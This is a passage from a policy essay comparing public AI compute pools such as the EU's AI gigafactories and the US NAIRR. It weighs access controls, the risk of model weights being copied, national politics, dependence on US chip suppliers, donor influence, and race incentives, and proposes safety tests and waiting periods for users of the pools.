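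In return, they would get more control than they have over published weights. An operator can record who uses its chips, set conditions and end access. The gigafactory operators would have to screen users and get approval before admitting risky ones from outside the approved countries. However, this control doesn't extend to what people make with the chips. Someone who trains a dangerous model on public compute can copy the weights before losing access, and NAIRR's openness rule could even require them to publish the weights. A public programme could avoid this by requiring a safety test before anyone copies a large model off its computers.

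Politics also affects where the chips go. Each EU member state pays only for a site on its own territory, and sites are expected in at least seven countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). This gives more governments a reason to contribute, but it spreads out chips that could best support a challenger if they were all in one place. A government could also favour a national company or refuse computing time to researchers who criticise it. NAIRR uses peer review, which offers some protection against this.

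Public ownership would not end dependence on the largest technology companies either. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, a set of slides from July by the European Commission official Ceccarelli (2026), puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100 per cent. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. The draft terms for bidders also require gigafactories with American chips to comply with any American limits on how those chips are used. Washington could therefore restrict a European rival much as it has restricted Moonshot. NAIRR has a different weakness. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that donate services to it, and Marciniak warns that such gifts can steer research towards topics that suit the donors.

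Unlike a compulsory licence, a public pool takes nothing from the leader, so it should do little to discourage the leader from investing. But a successful pool would add another developer to the race that Gan modelled, with the same incentive to move too fast. A government could reduce that risk by making the pool's users accept limits on dangerous research, such as a waiting period before they use a new model to help build the next one. These limits would not apply to the leader, however, unless the law extended them to private data centres.
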